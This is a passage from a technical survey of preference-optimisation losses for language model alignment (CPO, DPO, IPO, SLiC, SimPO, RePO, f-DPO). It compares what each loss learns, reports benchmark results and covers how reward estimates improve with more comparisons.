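A developer may still want the model to favour every preferred response. Yang and colleagues build this aim into the objective with Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π₀) + γ E[log(π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x))].

The last average runs over the preference dataset, and γ sets its importance. They derive an approximate loss that subtracts a margin from the implicit reward gap inside the logistic function:

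margin = γ (1/π₀(y⁺ | x) + 1/π₀(y⁻ | x)).

A winner must then lead by more than the margin before its loss falls below ln 2. At γ = 0, CPO is the same as DPO.

Yang and colleagues give a threshold for γ above which, they claim, the best CPO model favours the preferred response in every pair. For C against A at β = 2, the threshold is 0.064, which makes the margin 0.446. But the margin also applies to the 20% of records in which A wins, where it favours A. Minimising the expected loss over both kinds of record gives π(C)/π(A) = 0.93, so A is still more likely. The two become equally likely only when γ is about 0.09. The method can reverse the ranking, but the stated threshold is too low when verdicts on the same pair vary.

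The formula also needs adjusting for text, because a paragraph's probability is so small that the margin would be extremely large at γ = 0.25, the value used in the paper's main experiments. The implementation presumably rescales the margin.

In those experiments, Llama 3 8B Instruct had a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 26.6% with CPO and 25.1% with DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the win rates were 32.6% and 28.9%. The gap was much wider when the reference model was first damaged by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from part of the dataset, and each method was then run on the rest.

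| Share of data used to damage the reference model | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with a newer automatic judge, so they are not comparable with the earlier figures. They suggest that CPO is useful when the reference model is bad, because the margin pushes the trained model further from it. The experiment has no RLHF run at the same β, so the results don't show that DPO has departed from RLHF. Lowering β would also weaken the influence of a bad reference model, as it does in the three-response example when β falls from 2 to 1.

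## How the choice of loss changes what is learned

The proof that DPO recovers the intended model uses the logistic loss. Many later methods keep DPO's log-ratios but use them in a different loss, and some change the log-ratios too. Either change can alter the final model, even with unlimited comparisons, an exact Bradley–Terry reward and a model family that can represent any distribution.

### Generalized Preference Optimization

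*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) puts several of these methods into one family. Let u be the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, which is β times the difference between their log-ratios. Training minimises the average of f(u), and the methods differ in their choice of f. DPO uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−u)). Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses the squared loss, (u − 1)². Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge loss from support vector machines, max(0, 1 − u).

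To find what a loss learns from unlimited verdicts, fix one pair and let u be the lead of y over y'. The share η of records in which y wins has loss f(u), and the rest have loss f(−u). The best unrestricted u therefore minimises

η f(u) + (1 − η) f(−u).

The expected logistic loss has its minimum where u equals the log-odds, as the comparison with classification showed. For the squared loss, the derivative of the expected loss is 2η(u − 1) + 2(1 − η)(u + 1), or 2[u − (2η − 1)], so the minimum is at u = 2η − 1.

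Between u = −1 and u = 1, the expected hinge loss is 1 − (2η − 1)u, which falls as u rises if y wins more than half the time. Above 1, the records that y wins add no loss and the others add (1 − η)(1 + u), which rises with u. The minimum is therefore at u = 1 whether y wins 51% or 99% of the time. If y always wins, every u from 1 upwards has zero loss.

Tang and colleagues list three more losses from the classification literature. The table gives the minimisers for all six when η is above one half.

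| Loss | f(u) | Best u | At η = 0.8 | At η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−u)) | log(η/(1 − η)) | 1.386 | Infinity |
| Squared (IPO) | (u − 1)² | 2η − 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − u) | 1 | 1 | Any value from 1 up |
| Exponential | e^(−u) | ½ log(η/(1 − η)) | 0.693 | Infinity |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − u)² | 2η − 1 | 0.6 | Any value from 1 up |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^u)² | log(η/(1 − η)) | 1.386 | Infinity |

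For every loss except the hinge, the developer can recover η from u. The hinge loss preserves only which response wins more often. In the three-response example, with the pairs equally common, it gives B a lead of 1 over A and C a lead of 1 over B. It would give the same leads if C beat B 95% of the time instead of 67%.

Tang and colleagues require f to be decreasing at u = 0, which for a convex loss is the condition under which Bartlett and colleagues' guarantee holds. Tang and colleagues also prove that the model minimising the average of f(u) is the KL-regularised target for whichever reward minimises the same loss. Changing f therefore changes the reward inferred from the data, but not the formula that turns a reward into a model.

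### Identity Preference Optimization

Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, begin with the objective and derive the loss from it. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) writes out their general objective, which is to maximise

E[Ψ(η(x, y, y'))] − τ KL(π‖π₀),

where y comes from the model, y' comes from a fixed source of opponents, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. Ψ has the same role as the transformation h in Zhang and Ranganath's theorem on win rates. If Ψ is the log-odds and a Bradley–Terry reward exists, the objective is the one behind RLHF and DPO.

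The log-odds of a certain preference are infinite, so no finite τ can outweigh it. Azar and colleagues argue that DPO therefore overfits near-certain preferences and ignores the KL penalty. They propose the identity, Ψ(η) = η. This amounts to RLHF with a different reward, as *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, namely the average probability w(y) that a response beats a random opponent. That reward is at most 1. The target, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also gives, is

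π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(w(y)/τ).

A developer can reach this target without estimating w or running reinforcement learning.

1. Take the log-ratio log(π*/π₀) for two responses and subtract. The normalising constant cancels, leaving (w(y) − w(y'))/τ.
2. Record each verdict as 1/(2τ) if y wins and −1/(2τ) if y' wins. The average for a pair is (2η − 1)/(2τ).
3. Fit these numbers by least squares with a difference of scores, s(y) − s(y'). If both responses are independent draws from the source of opponents, the best score for y is its average recorded value against a random opponent, (2w(y) − 1)/(2τ), up to a shared constant.
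4. The fitted difference is then (w(y) − w(y'))/τ, exactly the log-ratio difference in step 1.

The resulting loss is the squared difference between the winner's lead in log-ratio and 1/(2τ). With β = 2τ, it equals (u − 1)² up to a constant factor, so we can use β for both methods.

Suppose the developer compares only A and C, and C always wins. Under the reference model, C is 0.4 times as likely as A. DPO increases this ratio without limit for any β. IPO stops when the log of the ratio has risen by 1/β, so C ends up 1.09 times as likely as A at β = 1 and 2.96 times as likely at β = 0.5.

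Azar and colleagues give an example, repeated by Tang and colleagues, with three responses, a uniform reference model and one comparison of each pair. The first response beats the other two, and the second beats the third. DPO moves towards always giving the first response. At β = 1, IPO's solution gives the three responses probabilities of 0.563, 0.289 and 0.148. At β = 0.1, it gives the first response 99.9% of the time, so IPO can also produce an almost deterministic model, but only if the developer chooses a small β.

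If the judge would prefer C every time, DPO's solution isn't obviously wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference with probability 1 implies an infinite reward gap, which outweighs any finite penalty. The case for IPO is stronger when each pair is judged only once, since a single win is weak evidence of whether η is 0.6 or 1.

Like DPO, IPO doesn't limit the probability of every response. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* notes that both losses keep the ratio of two probabilities near its reference value without keeping each probability near its own reference value. A low loss under either one therefore doesn't rule out a model that mostly answers with the gibberish response D.

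### The cost of the squared loss

For B against A and for C against B, η is 2/3, so a lead of 1/3 minimizes the squared loss. For C against A, η is 4/5, and the minimizing lead is 3/5. But C's lead over A must equal the sum of the other two leads, which would be 2/3. No scores can produce all three minimizing leads, even though the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

The fit can't match every pair exactly, so the result depends on which pairs the judge sees most. The table shows the result in two cases, one where all three pairs are equally common and one where both responses come from the reference model.

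| Pair | True reward gap | Squared-loss target | Fit, pairs equally common | Fit, reference model as source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.693 | 0.333 | 0.311 | 0.320 |
| C over B | 0.693 | 0.333 | 0.311 | 0.300 |
| C over A | 1.386 | 0.600 | 0.622 | 0.620 |

The last column is twice the difference in average win probability, w. B is now slightly closer to C than to A, although the true rewards are evenly spaced. With DPO, the choice of source would not matter here. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the IPO solution as an explicit function of the preferences, the sampling distribution and the reference model, which makes the effect of sampling easy to study.

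The squared loss also barely distinguishes between very strong preferences. Its targets for η = 0.99 and η = 0.999 are 0.98 and 0.998, while the log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9. This protects against overfitting, but it loses information if the judge's near-certainty is real.

Chen and colleagues show that a model with zero IPO loss must still rank a pair incorrectly if the reference model favours the loser by more than 1/(2τ) in log-probability. The same trade-off between preference and reference made DPO's target favour A at β = 2.

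### How strongly each loss holds the model back

Comparing losses at the same β is misleading because β has a different effect in each. At β = 1, the IPO target in the example is (0.389, 0.322, 0.289), much closer to the reference model than DPO's (0.263, 0.316, 0.421), but we can infer little about the losses themselves from this difference.

Tang and colleagues make the settings comparable by expanding a smooth loss around u = 0, where training starts. Write ρ for the difference in log-ratios, so u = βρ. Then

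E[f(βρ)] ≈ f(0) + f'(0) β E[ρ] + ½ f''(0) β² E[ρ²].

The second term rewards raising winners over losers, and the third penalises any departure from the reference model's ratios. Near the reference model, every smooth loss therefore behaves like the squared loss with β multiplied by |f''(0)/f'(0)|. This factor is 1 for the squared and exponential losses and 1/2 for the logistic and Savage losses. Because DPO uses the logistic loss and IPO uses the squared loss, DPO needs about twice IPO's β to keep the model equally close to the reference.

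In the example, the IPO target at β = 0.446 is (0.261, 0.321, 0.419), which has the same KL divergence from the reference model as the DPO target at β = 1. Both targets have a win rate of 0.571 against the reference model. With moderate preferences and the right β, the choice between these two losses hardly affects the best model.

The losses differ more further from the reference model. When u is large, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses still push it higher, but with decreasing force. The hinge and truncated squared losses stop pushing once u reaches 1, and the squared loss pushes it back down towards 1. When verdicts are certain, any u of 1 or more minimizes the hinge loss, so the loss doesn't exclude extreme solutions. Avoiding them depends on training stopping when the loss reaches zero.

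The penalty in the expansion also differs from a KL penalty in that it applies to responses in the dataset, whereas the gradient of the KL divergence depends on responses that the model itself produces. Tang and colleagues measured the squared penalty and the KL divergence in a summarisation task. The two were correlated while the model stayed close to the reference model, where the KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 32 and the squared penalty from about 0.03 to 3. With a small β, the model moved further from the reference model and the correlation weakened.

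The same work compared all six losses on summarisation, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the true judge. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, and β varied across runs. For every loss, performance rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point, with peaks of similar height at similar KL divergences. The two squared losses did best at β near 1, and most of the others at β near 10. The expansion predicts a difference in this direction, but a smaller one. In a second test, where the language model PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries, the six losses were again about equally good, and the choice of β seemed to matter more.

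### Proper losses and links

The squared loss fails to fit a Bradley–Terry reward, while the Savage loss, which also contains a square, fits it exactly. We can explain this difference by splitting a loss into two parts.

Suppose a predictor reports a probability q that y wins. It pays ℓ₁(q) if y wins and ℓ₀(q) if y loses. The loss is proper if an honest report, q = η, minimises the expected payment

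η ℓ₁(q) + (1 − η) ℓ₀(q),

and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The log loss, −log q and −log(1 − q), is strictly proper. So is the squared probability loss, (1 − q)² and q².

A link converts the probability q into a score u. The logistic link is u = log(q/(1 − q)), and a linear link is u = 2q − 1. The log loss with the logistic link gives DPO's loss. Combining the squared probability loss with the linear link gives IPO's loss, up to a factor of four, and combining it with the logistic link gives the Savage loss. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reward differences match the log-odds, so any strictly proper loss with the logistic link can fit them if it treats wins and losses symmetrically. The misfit in IPO is therefore caused by its linear link.

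In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this theory to study how closely a loss must depend on a model of human choice. They replace the Bradley–Terry model with a much wider class in which the probability of choosing y over y' is F(U(y) − U(y')), where U is a utility and F is any strictly increasing function with values between 0 and 1. The probabilities of choosing y and choosing y' may add up to less than one, so a judge can decline to choose. Each response still has a single utility, so the class excludes cyclic preferences.

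By their main theorem, any strictly monotonic training loss can be combined with any such F.

1. Use F to convert the score into a probability, and define ℓ₀ so that the payment after a loss equals the training loss.
2. A proper loss must satisfy q ℓ₁'(q) + (1 − q) ℓ₀'(q) = 0, because an honest report has to be optimal. This equation determines ℓ₁ up to a constant.
3. Since ℓ₀ increases with q, ℓ₁ decreases, and the pair is strictly proper.

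Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that designers can ignore the choice model, because a suitable proper loss always exists, seems too strong. A preference dataset puts the winner first in every record, so training uses the same function f whichever response wins. Training never uses the ℓ₁ from step 2 unless the loss is symmetric, meaning ℓ₁(q) = ℓ₀(1 − q).

With the exponential loss and the logistic F, the construction gives ℓ₀ = q/(1 − q) and ℓ₁ = log((1 − q)/q), which are strictly proper together. Ordinary training instead uses the loss (1 − q)/q when y wins. Minimising its expected value for C against A gives q = 2/3, although C wins 4/5 of the time. The theorem establishes that a proper loss exists, but not that ordinary training recovers the judge's probabilities under every choice model.

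### Dispensing with convexity

The theorem requires the loss to be monotonic but doesn't require it to be convex. It therefore permits many non-convex losses and excludes IPO's squared loss, which rises again above u = 1. The Savage loss never exceeds 1, so it can't be convex, but it still recovers the log-odds.

Monotonicity alone is not enough, though. Zhou and colleagues test a non-convex loss that equals e^(−u) when u is at least log(2/a) and a − (a²/4)e^u below that point. It caps the loss on any one record at a, which reduces the influence of badly misranked pairs. For C against A with a = 3, the expected loss is 1 at u = 0, 0.775 at u = 0.693 and 0.617 at u = 3. It keeps falling towards 0.6, so it has no minimum at any finite u. IPO was meant to prevent this runaway behaviour, which occurs here even though the preference is not certain, since A wins a fifth of the comparisons.

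They compared this loss with the exponential loss by training Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and averaging two runs.

| Cap a | Win rate against the exponential loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | 53.0% |
| 6 | 54.5% |
| 10 | 44.6% |

The non-convex loss approaches the exponential loss as a grows, so its win rate should approach 50%. Instead, the win rate was furthest from 50% at the largest a, which suggests the results are very noisy. Zhou and colleagues call this a toy experiment, and it shows little more than that training with a non-convex loss is possible.

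### What the ReLU loss discards

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, make an argument for a different loss shape. RePO uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), and minimises

max(0, γ − M),

where M is the winner's lead in average log-probability per token and γ is a margin. RePO has no reference model. For a positive γ, its loss is a rescaled hinge loss, so with varying verdicts the best lead for a single pair is γ whenever η is between one half and one.

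The theoretical case for RePO concerns the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong ranking and 0 otherwise. For M between −a and b, the convex envelope of this loss, meaning the highest convex function that never exceeds it, is max(0, −M)/a. The proof uses the fact that no convex function below the 0–1 loss can rise above the straight line from 1 at M = −a to 0 at M = 0. Wu and colleagues conclude that the ReLU loss keeps the optimum of the 0–1 loss while allowing gradient-based training.

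However, the envelope has γ = 0, so the theorem leaves out the positive margin γ that training uses and that makes the loss useful. At γ = 0, the expected loss for C against A is 0.8 max(0, −M) + 0.2 max(0, M), which is lowest at M = 0. A model that scores every response equally therefore minimises the envelope on every pair. It also minimises the 0–1 loss as Wu and colleagues define it, but only because they count a tie as correct. If a tie counted as half correct, the two minima would differ. Also, taking the envelope of one record's loss doesn't give the envelope of the average loss over conflicting records.

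Their experiments are consistent with this. Performance depended strongly on γ, rising and then falling as γ increased, and a schedule that raised γ from 0 to 0.2 during training did poorly.

A pair whose lead exceeds γ has zero gradient, so it does not affect training. With γ = 0.4, 48% of pairs were above this cutoff at step 200 of a 467-step run, and 58% were at step 400. The remaining pairs all have the same weight, regardless of how strong the preference is or how badly the model misranks them. A variant called RePO++ restores DPO's logistic weighting below the cutoff but still ignores pairs above it.

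RePO is also the limit of an earlier method, SimPO, whose loss is log(1 + e^(β(γ − M))). Dividing this loss by β and letting β go to infinity gives RePO's loss, max(0, γ − M). In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, SimPO improved as β rose from 1 to 10 and then did about as well as RePO.

### Other divergences

A designer can leave f alone and change the penalty in the objective. The penalty so far, KL(π‖π₀), is the reverse KL divergence. In 2024, Wang, Jiang and colleagues proposed f-DPO in *Beyond Reverse KL*, which extends DPO to a wider class of divergences. Each has the form

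D(π‖π₀) = E over π₀ of g(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where g is convex. Reverse KL has g(t) = t log t, and forward KL, which is KL(π₀‖π), has g(t) = −log t.

If every response has a positive probability at the optimum, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

r(y) = β g'(π(y)/π₀(y)) + λ,

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in reward differences just as log Z did. DPO's log-ratio becomes g'(π/π₀), and the rest of the method is unchanged. The logistic loss still recovers the true reward gaps, but the same gaps now lead to a different model.

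With forward KL, the solution is π(y) = βπ₀(y)/(λ − r(y)). In the example with β = 1, this is (0.275, 0.266, 0.460), compared with (0.263, 0.316, 0.421) for reverse KL. Forward KL gives more probability to C and less to B.

The difference grows with the rewards. If we multiply them all by ten, reverse KL leaves A with a probability of about two in a million, while forward KL leaves it with 3.6%. Reverse KL reduces a bad response's probability exponentially with the reward gap, while forward KL reduces it only in inverse proportion to the gap. Forward KL therefore preserves more variety, but also more of whatever the judges dislike. Another option is to add a χ² term, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily.

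Zhou and colleagues consider Bregman divergences instead. They show that with more than two responses, KL is the only one that satisfies their properness condition and lets each response's reward term depend only on that response's probability. They acknowledge that f-DPO falls outside their framework, but this is not evidence that f-DPO works badly.

### Margins, length normalisation and the reference model

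SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, modifies DPO by removing the reference model, dividing each log-probability by the response's length in tokens, and requiring the preferred response's score to exceed the other's by a margin.

Removing only the reference model from the loss makes the target exp(r/β), rescaled to sum to one. At β = 1, this is the judge's density under Luce's rule. The optimum no longer reflects the reference model's preference for A. In practice, training starts from a fluent model and makes limited changes, so some of the starting model's tendencies survive even though nothing in the loss preserves them.

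Dividing by length changes the target to

π(y) = exp(|y| (r(y) + c)/β),

where |y| is the number of tokens and c makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose β is 10, A and B have 10 tokens each, and C has 20. The target is then (0.173, 0.347, 0.480). If C also had 10 tokens, its probability would be 0.571. The judge's verdicts are the same in both cases. Length normalisation therefore builds in an assumption about how judges treat length, which matches the length-adjusted rule that Dumoulin and colleagues simulated.

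Zhou and colleagues derive this length correction by finding the single probability closest to all the token probabilities in a response. If KL divergence measures closeness, this is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, whose logarithm is the response's log-probability divided by its length. Another divergence gives a correction that adds a multiple of the length, as the R-DPO method does.

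Adding a margin m to the logistic loss enlarges the score gaps between responses and distorts their proportions. The loss becomes log(1 + e^(m − u)), where u is the preferred response's lead in score. Without the margin, the best unrestricted lead is 0.693 for a preference of 2/3 and 1.386 for a preference of 4/5, so two of the smaller leads add up to exactly the larger one. At m = 1, the best leads are 1.200 and 2.154. Two leads of 1.200 add up to 2.400 instead of 2.154, so no Bradley–Terry reward can fit all these leads exactly.

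SimPO, like CPO, applies its margin to whichever response wins. This differs from home advantage in sport, which Zhou and colleagues use as an analogy to justify margins, because we know which team is at home before the match.

*Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal, 2024) rewrites SimPO as DPO with a manufactured reference model. A constant margin then corresponds to a reference model that favours every winner by the same factor. No actual model can do this when the same pair has different winners in different comparisons.

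Richardson and colleagues more broadly aim to express each loss as a logical formula about which predictions should hold. A loss with n model predictions has 2^n combinations of true and false. Each combination can count for the preference, against it, both or neither, so there are 4^(2^n) definable structures. DPO uses four predictions, one for each of two responses under each of two models, which gives 4^16, or about 4.3 billion structures. This count excludes the shape of f and the value of β, so it doesn't distinguish logistic from squared loss. It also doesn't measure how many of the structures would be useful. Richardson and colleagues use the logical relations between formulas to narrow the search.

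SimPO's β and γ are also hard to set. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) replaces them with a single ratio margin, which the developer sets before training to a quantile of the reward gaps. It reports better performance with less tuning.

### Comparisons of trained models

Wu and colleagues trained several instruction-tuned models with each method, tuning the settings separately. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The two Llama columns use the same model, but different reward models ranked the training responses.

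| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B, second dataset | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 24.0% | 19.0% | 24.0% | 48.7% |
| SLiC | 26.9% | 24.1% | 33.9% | 65.1% |
| IPO | 35.9% | 22.3% | 40.6% | 62.6% |
| DPO | 40.2% | 20.3% | 48.2% | 70.4% |
| SimPO | 43.8% | 30.2% | 55.6% | 72.4% |
| RePO | 46.7% | 30.4% | 57.7% | 73.6% |

Comparing IPO with DPO best isolates the effect of the loss shape, because both use the same log-ratios. DPO scores 4 to 8 points higher on three of the four comparisons and 2 points lower on Mistral. But the search ranges probably favoured DPO. Wu and colleagues tried DPO with β from 0.01 to 0.1 and IPO with τ from 0.01 to 1. By the expansion around u = 0, DPO's range corresponds to τ between 0.0025 and 0.025, which contains only one of the four values of τ they tried. The other three are larger and kept the model much closer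 to the reference model.

SLiC's low scores don't isolate the effect of the hinge loss either, because SLiC also lacks a reference model and adds an imitation term. RePO, which also has a hinge-shaped loss, scores highest. A better test is to use the ReLU loss in DPO while keeping the reference model. This change raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.2% to 50.3% on the second Llama dataset and from 70.4% to 73.8% on Gemma, though the altered method also has a margin to tune, which plain DPO lacks.

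The ranking of the losses changes with the evaluation. With the second Llama dataset, DPO and RePO both scored 35.2% on Arena-Hard, ahead of SimPO's 33.6%. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared DPO with SimPO on Tülu 3 8B, using one dataset in which the preferred responses came from a slightly larger model than the rejected ones. DPO averaged 63.4 over 11 benchmarks and SimPO 62.4. Most of that gap came from AlpacaEval 2, where DPO scored 36.1 and SimPO 28.4, the reverse of the ranking Wu and colleagues found. SimPO did slightly better on coding.

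*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to prefer the squared loss. Its bound on how far the learned model falls short depends on the curvature of the loss and on how well the data cover the relevant responses. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but the second derivative of the logistic loss falls from 0.25 at u = 0 to 0.007 at u = 5, so a large error in a strong preference hardly changes the logistic loss. The paper also reports an advantage for the squared loss on a summarisation task, whereas Tang and colleagues found no loss clearly better on theirs.

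## How estimates improve with more comparisons

Most of the guarantees so far assumed unlimited verdicts. With a finite dataset, more comparisons reduce three different errors:

- the error in the predicted preferences, measured by the excess risk on the pairs that judges tend to see;
- the error in the reward, measured by the gaps between responses, including responses that judges rarely compare;
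- the error in value, which is how far the trained model falls short of the best achievable KL-regularised objective.

The first error can be small while the other two are large. In the three-response example, suppose the developer collects 990 comparisons between A and B and 10 between B and C. B beats A 660 times, which is exactly the true proportion. C beats B 4 times instead of the expected 6 or 7; the chance of 4 wins or fewer is about 8%. The fitted reward then puts C 0.405 below B, although C's true reward is 0.693 above B's.

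The excess risk is only 0.0014, because the mistake affects one comparison in a hundred. But the reward gap between B and C is wrong by 1.1, and a model trained on this reward at β = 1 gives C a probability of 0.195 instead of 0.421. The trained model's objective value is 0.527, compared with 0.485 for the reference model and 0.642 for the true target, so training achieves only about a quarter of the possible gain.

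A large reward error can also be harmless, because errors matter most when they give a bad response a high fitted reward. For example, if the gibberish response D has a true reward of −7 and a fitted reward of −4, the model still produces it only about once in 10,000 answers.

### Connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues bound the reward error with a quantity they call connectivity. Write Δf for the gap that a reward f assigns to a pair of responses. The connectivity of a dataset is

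λ = min over f and g of E[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var(f − g),

where f and g are any two different rewards in the class that the developer is fitting. The average on top runs over the comparison distribution, and the variance underneath runs over the responses on which the developer will test the reward. If λ is small, some pair of rewards nearly agree on the comparisons but disagree on the test responses, so the data can hardly tell them apart.

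For a single prompt with m responses, tested equally often, the connectivity λ is m times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian matrix. Each line in the graph is weighted by its pair's share of the comparisons. The matrix has each response's total weight on the diagonal and minus the pair weights elsewhere. Connectivity is zero when the graph splits into unconnected groups.

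In an example with three responses, 99% of comparisons are between A and B and 1% are between B and C. If two rewards agree on A and B but differ by 1 on C, the average in the numerator is 0.01 and the variance is 2/9, so the ratio is 0.045. The exact minimum ratio is almost the same.

| Comparisons | Connectivity | Mean squared gap error with 10,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| All three pairs equally often | 3 | 0.0010 |
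| Half A with B, half B with C | 1.5 | 0.0012 |
| 99% A with B, 1% B with C | 0.045 | 0.0303 |

The last column averages over all three pairs and uses the standard large-sample formula for maximum likelihood. Leaving out the comparison of A with C increases the squared error only slightly, but making C rare increases it thirtyfold. The same formula gives an expected excess risk of 0.0001 in every row, so the developer couldn't detect the worse design from the loss on new comparisons of the same kind.

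The general bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared gap error on test pairs is at most a constant times

(1/λ) × (1/c) × (complexity + M √(log(2/δ)/n)).

Here n is the number of comparisons. The complexity term measures how well the reward class can fit random labels, and c and M depend on B, the largest reward allowed. The theorem assumes that the true reward belongs to the class and that the verdicts follow it.

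1. With enough comparisons, the training loss is close to the expected loss for every reward in the class, so the fitted reward has a low excess risk.
2. The logistic loss curves upwards, so a low excess risk limits the gap errors on compared pairs. The curvature is at least c = σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B)).
3. Dividing by λ turns a limit on compared pairs into a limit on test pairs.

The second step makes the bound much larger when preferences are strong. The factor 1/c is about 10 at B = 1 and about 22,000 at B = 5, because near-certain verdicts give little information about the exact size of a gap. The bound also shrinks only as 1/√n, whereas the squared error in the table shrinks as 1/n. The bound is more useful for showing what makes learning hard than for predicting how many comparisons a developer needs.

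### Margin

A developer who only needs the right order can tolerate some error in the reward. If the true gap between two responses is 1.386, as for C and A, a fitted gap has the right sign unless it is wrong by at least 1.386. B and A allow only half as much error. Pukdee and colleagues call the true gap the margin, and they show that for any threshold k, the share of test pairs in the right order is at least

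share of pairs with a margin of at least k − (mean squared gap error) / k².

The subtracted term comes from Markov's inequality, which limits how many pairs can have an error larger than k. In the example, every pair has a margin of at least ln 2, so with k = ln 2 and the poor design in the table, the reward ranks at least 94% of pairs correctly on average.

Pukdee and colleagues tested both factors on synthetic data with 16 responses. When they spaced the true rewards evenly without changing their order, a network learned the order from far fewer comparisons, and the gain was largest on the pairs with the smallest original margins. They also varied how often the losing responses were good. Connectivity was low when the losers were very bad or very good, and low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy. High connectivity did not ensure good accuracy, which is expected of a worst-case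 measure.

Widening the margins and increasing connectivity at the same time can be difficult. In these experiments, multiplying the true reward by a larger number widened the margins but reduced connectivity. Choosing the losing responses to maximise connectivity helped when the margins were already wide but made little difference when they were narrow.

### Reward models trained on four datasets

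Pukdee and colleagues then trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. Each reward was a linear function of frozen embeddings (the lists of numbers a network uses to represent text) from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They tested all the models on the same UltraFeedback comparisons, relabeled by a separate reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity, × 10⁻⁴ | Accuracy |
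|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the narrowest margins of the four datasets, but it outperforms HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to connectivity, since HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. SHP has the highest connectivity, but UltraFeedback performs best, which they attribute to its wider margins.

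This is weak evidence because there are only four datasets and two explanatory factors. HH-RLHF has higher connectivity and a slightly wider margin than PKU-SafeRLHF, yet its accuracy is no better. The margins also come from the fitted rewards, because the true rewards are unknown.

The connectivity figures are also puzzling. By the general definition, a dataset has a connectivity of 1 to its own distribution, so UltraFeedback should score near 1, not 0.0009. Sampling error in a space with thousands of dimensions, or a different normalisation, might explain the gap. UltraFeedback may have done best simply because its training and test data came from the same collection.

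### Approximation, structure and estimation

The bound above assumes that the true reward exists and that the class contains it. Wills and colleagues drop both assumptions and bound only the excess risk. They consider an implicit reward computed by a ReLU network, a standard neural network, and clipped to lie between −B and B. With probability at least 1 − α, the network with the lowest training loss has an excess risk of at most

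C (LN)^(−4s/d) + I/24 + 8R + 2M √(log(2/α)/(2n)).

The term with L and N is approximation error. L and N set the network's depth and width, and d is the number of input dimensions. The exponent s, which is at most 1, measures how smooth the best-fitting reward is. The structural error, I/24, is the same triangle-curl term as in the bound for unlimited data. The last two terms are estimation error, where R is again a measure of the class's complexity and M = log(1 + e^(2B)). Collecting more comparisons reduces only the estimation error. Enlarging the network reduces the approximation error but can increase R.

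The worst-case bounds are weak. With 100 input dimensions and s = 1, halving the approximation term requires multiplying LN by 2²⁵, or about 34 million. With B = 5, 10,000 comparisons and α = 0.05, the last term alone is 0.27. The calibration inequality then allows a loss in accuracy of up to 0.74, which is no useful limit. A million comparisons would lower that bound to 0.23. Real networks probably do much better than this, so the decomposition is more useful for diagnosis. If neither more data nor a larger network lowers the loss on held-out comparisons, the remaining loss may come from structural error or from ordinary disagreement between judges, which is part of the minimum loss L*.

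### Mislabelled comparisons

Judges also make mistakes. If each label flips with probability ε, a preference probability η becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)η, and its distance from one half is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. Finding the more popular response in a nearly evenly split pair therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. That is 4 times as many at ε = 0.25 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

Im and Li prove a related result for models trained with DPO, IPO or SLiC for a limited number of gradient steps. In their setting, each prompt belongs to one of two groups, and the groups have opposite preferences between the same two one-token responses. The prompts' embeddings cluster around a different direction for each group. Write κ for how tightly they cluster and d for the number of dimensions. If the directions are far enough apart and ε is below one half by a margin of order ((2 + κ)/κ) √(log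 n / n), then with high probability the share of new pairs that the model gets wrong is at most a constant times

exp(−dκ² / (5(2 + κ))).

This limit on the final error doesn't depend on ε, so below the threshold, mislabelling affects only the amount of data required. With 4,096 dimensions, the exponential is 0.02 at κ = 0.1 and about one in eight billion at κ = 0.25. For loosely clustered data, the number of comparisons must grow at least as fast as 1/(κ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithms.

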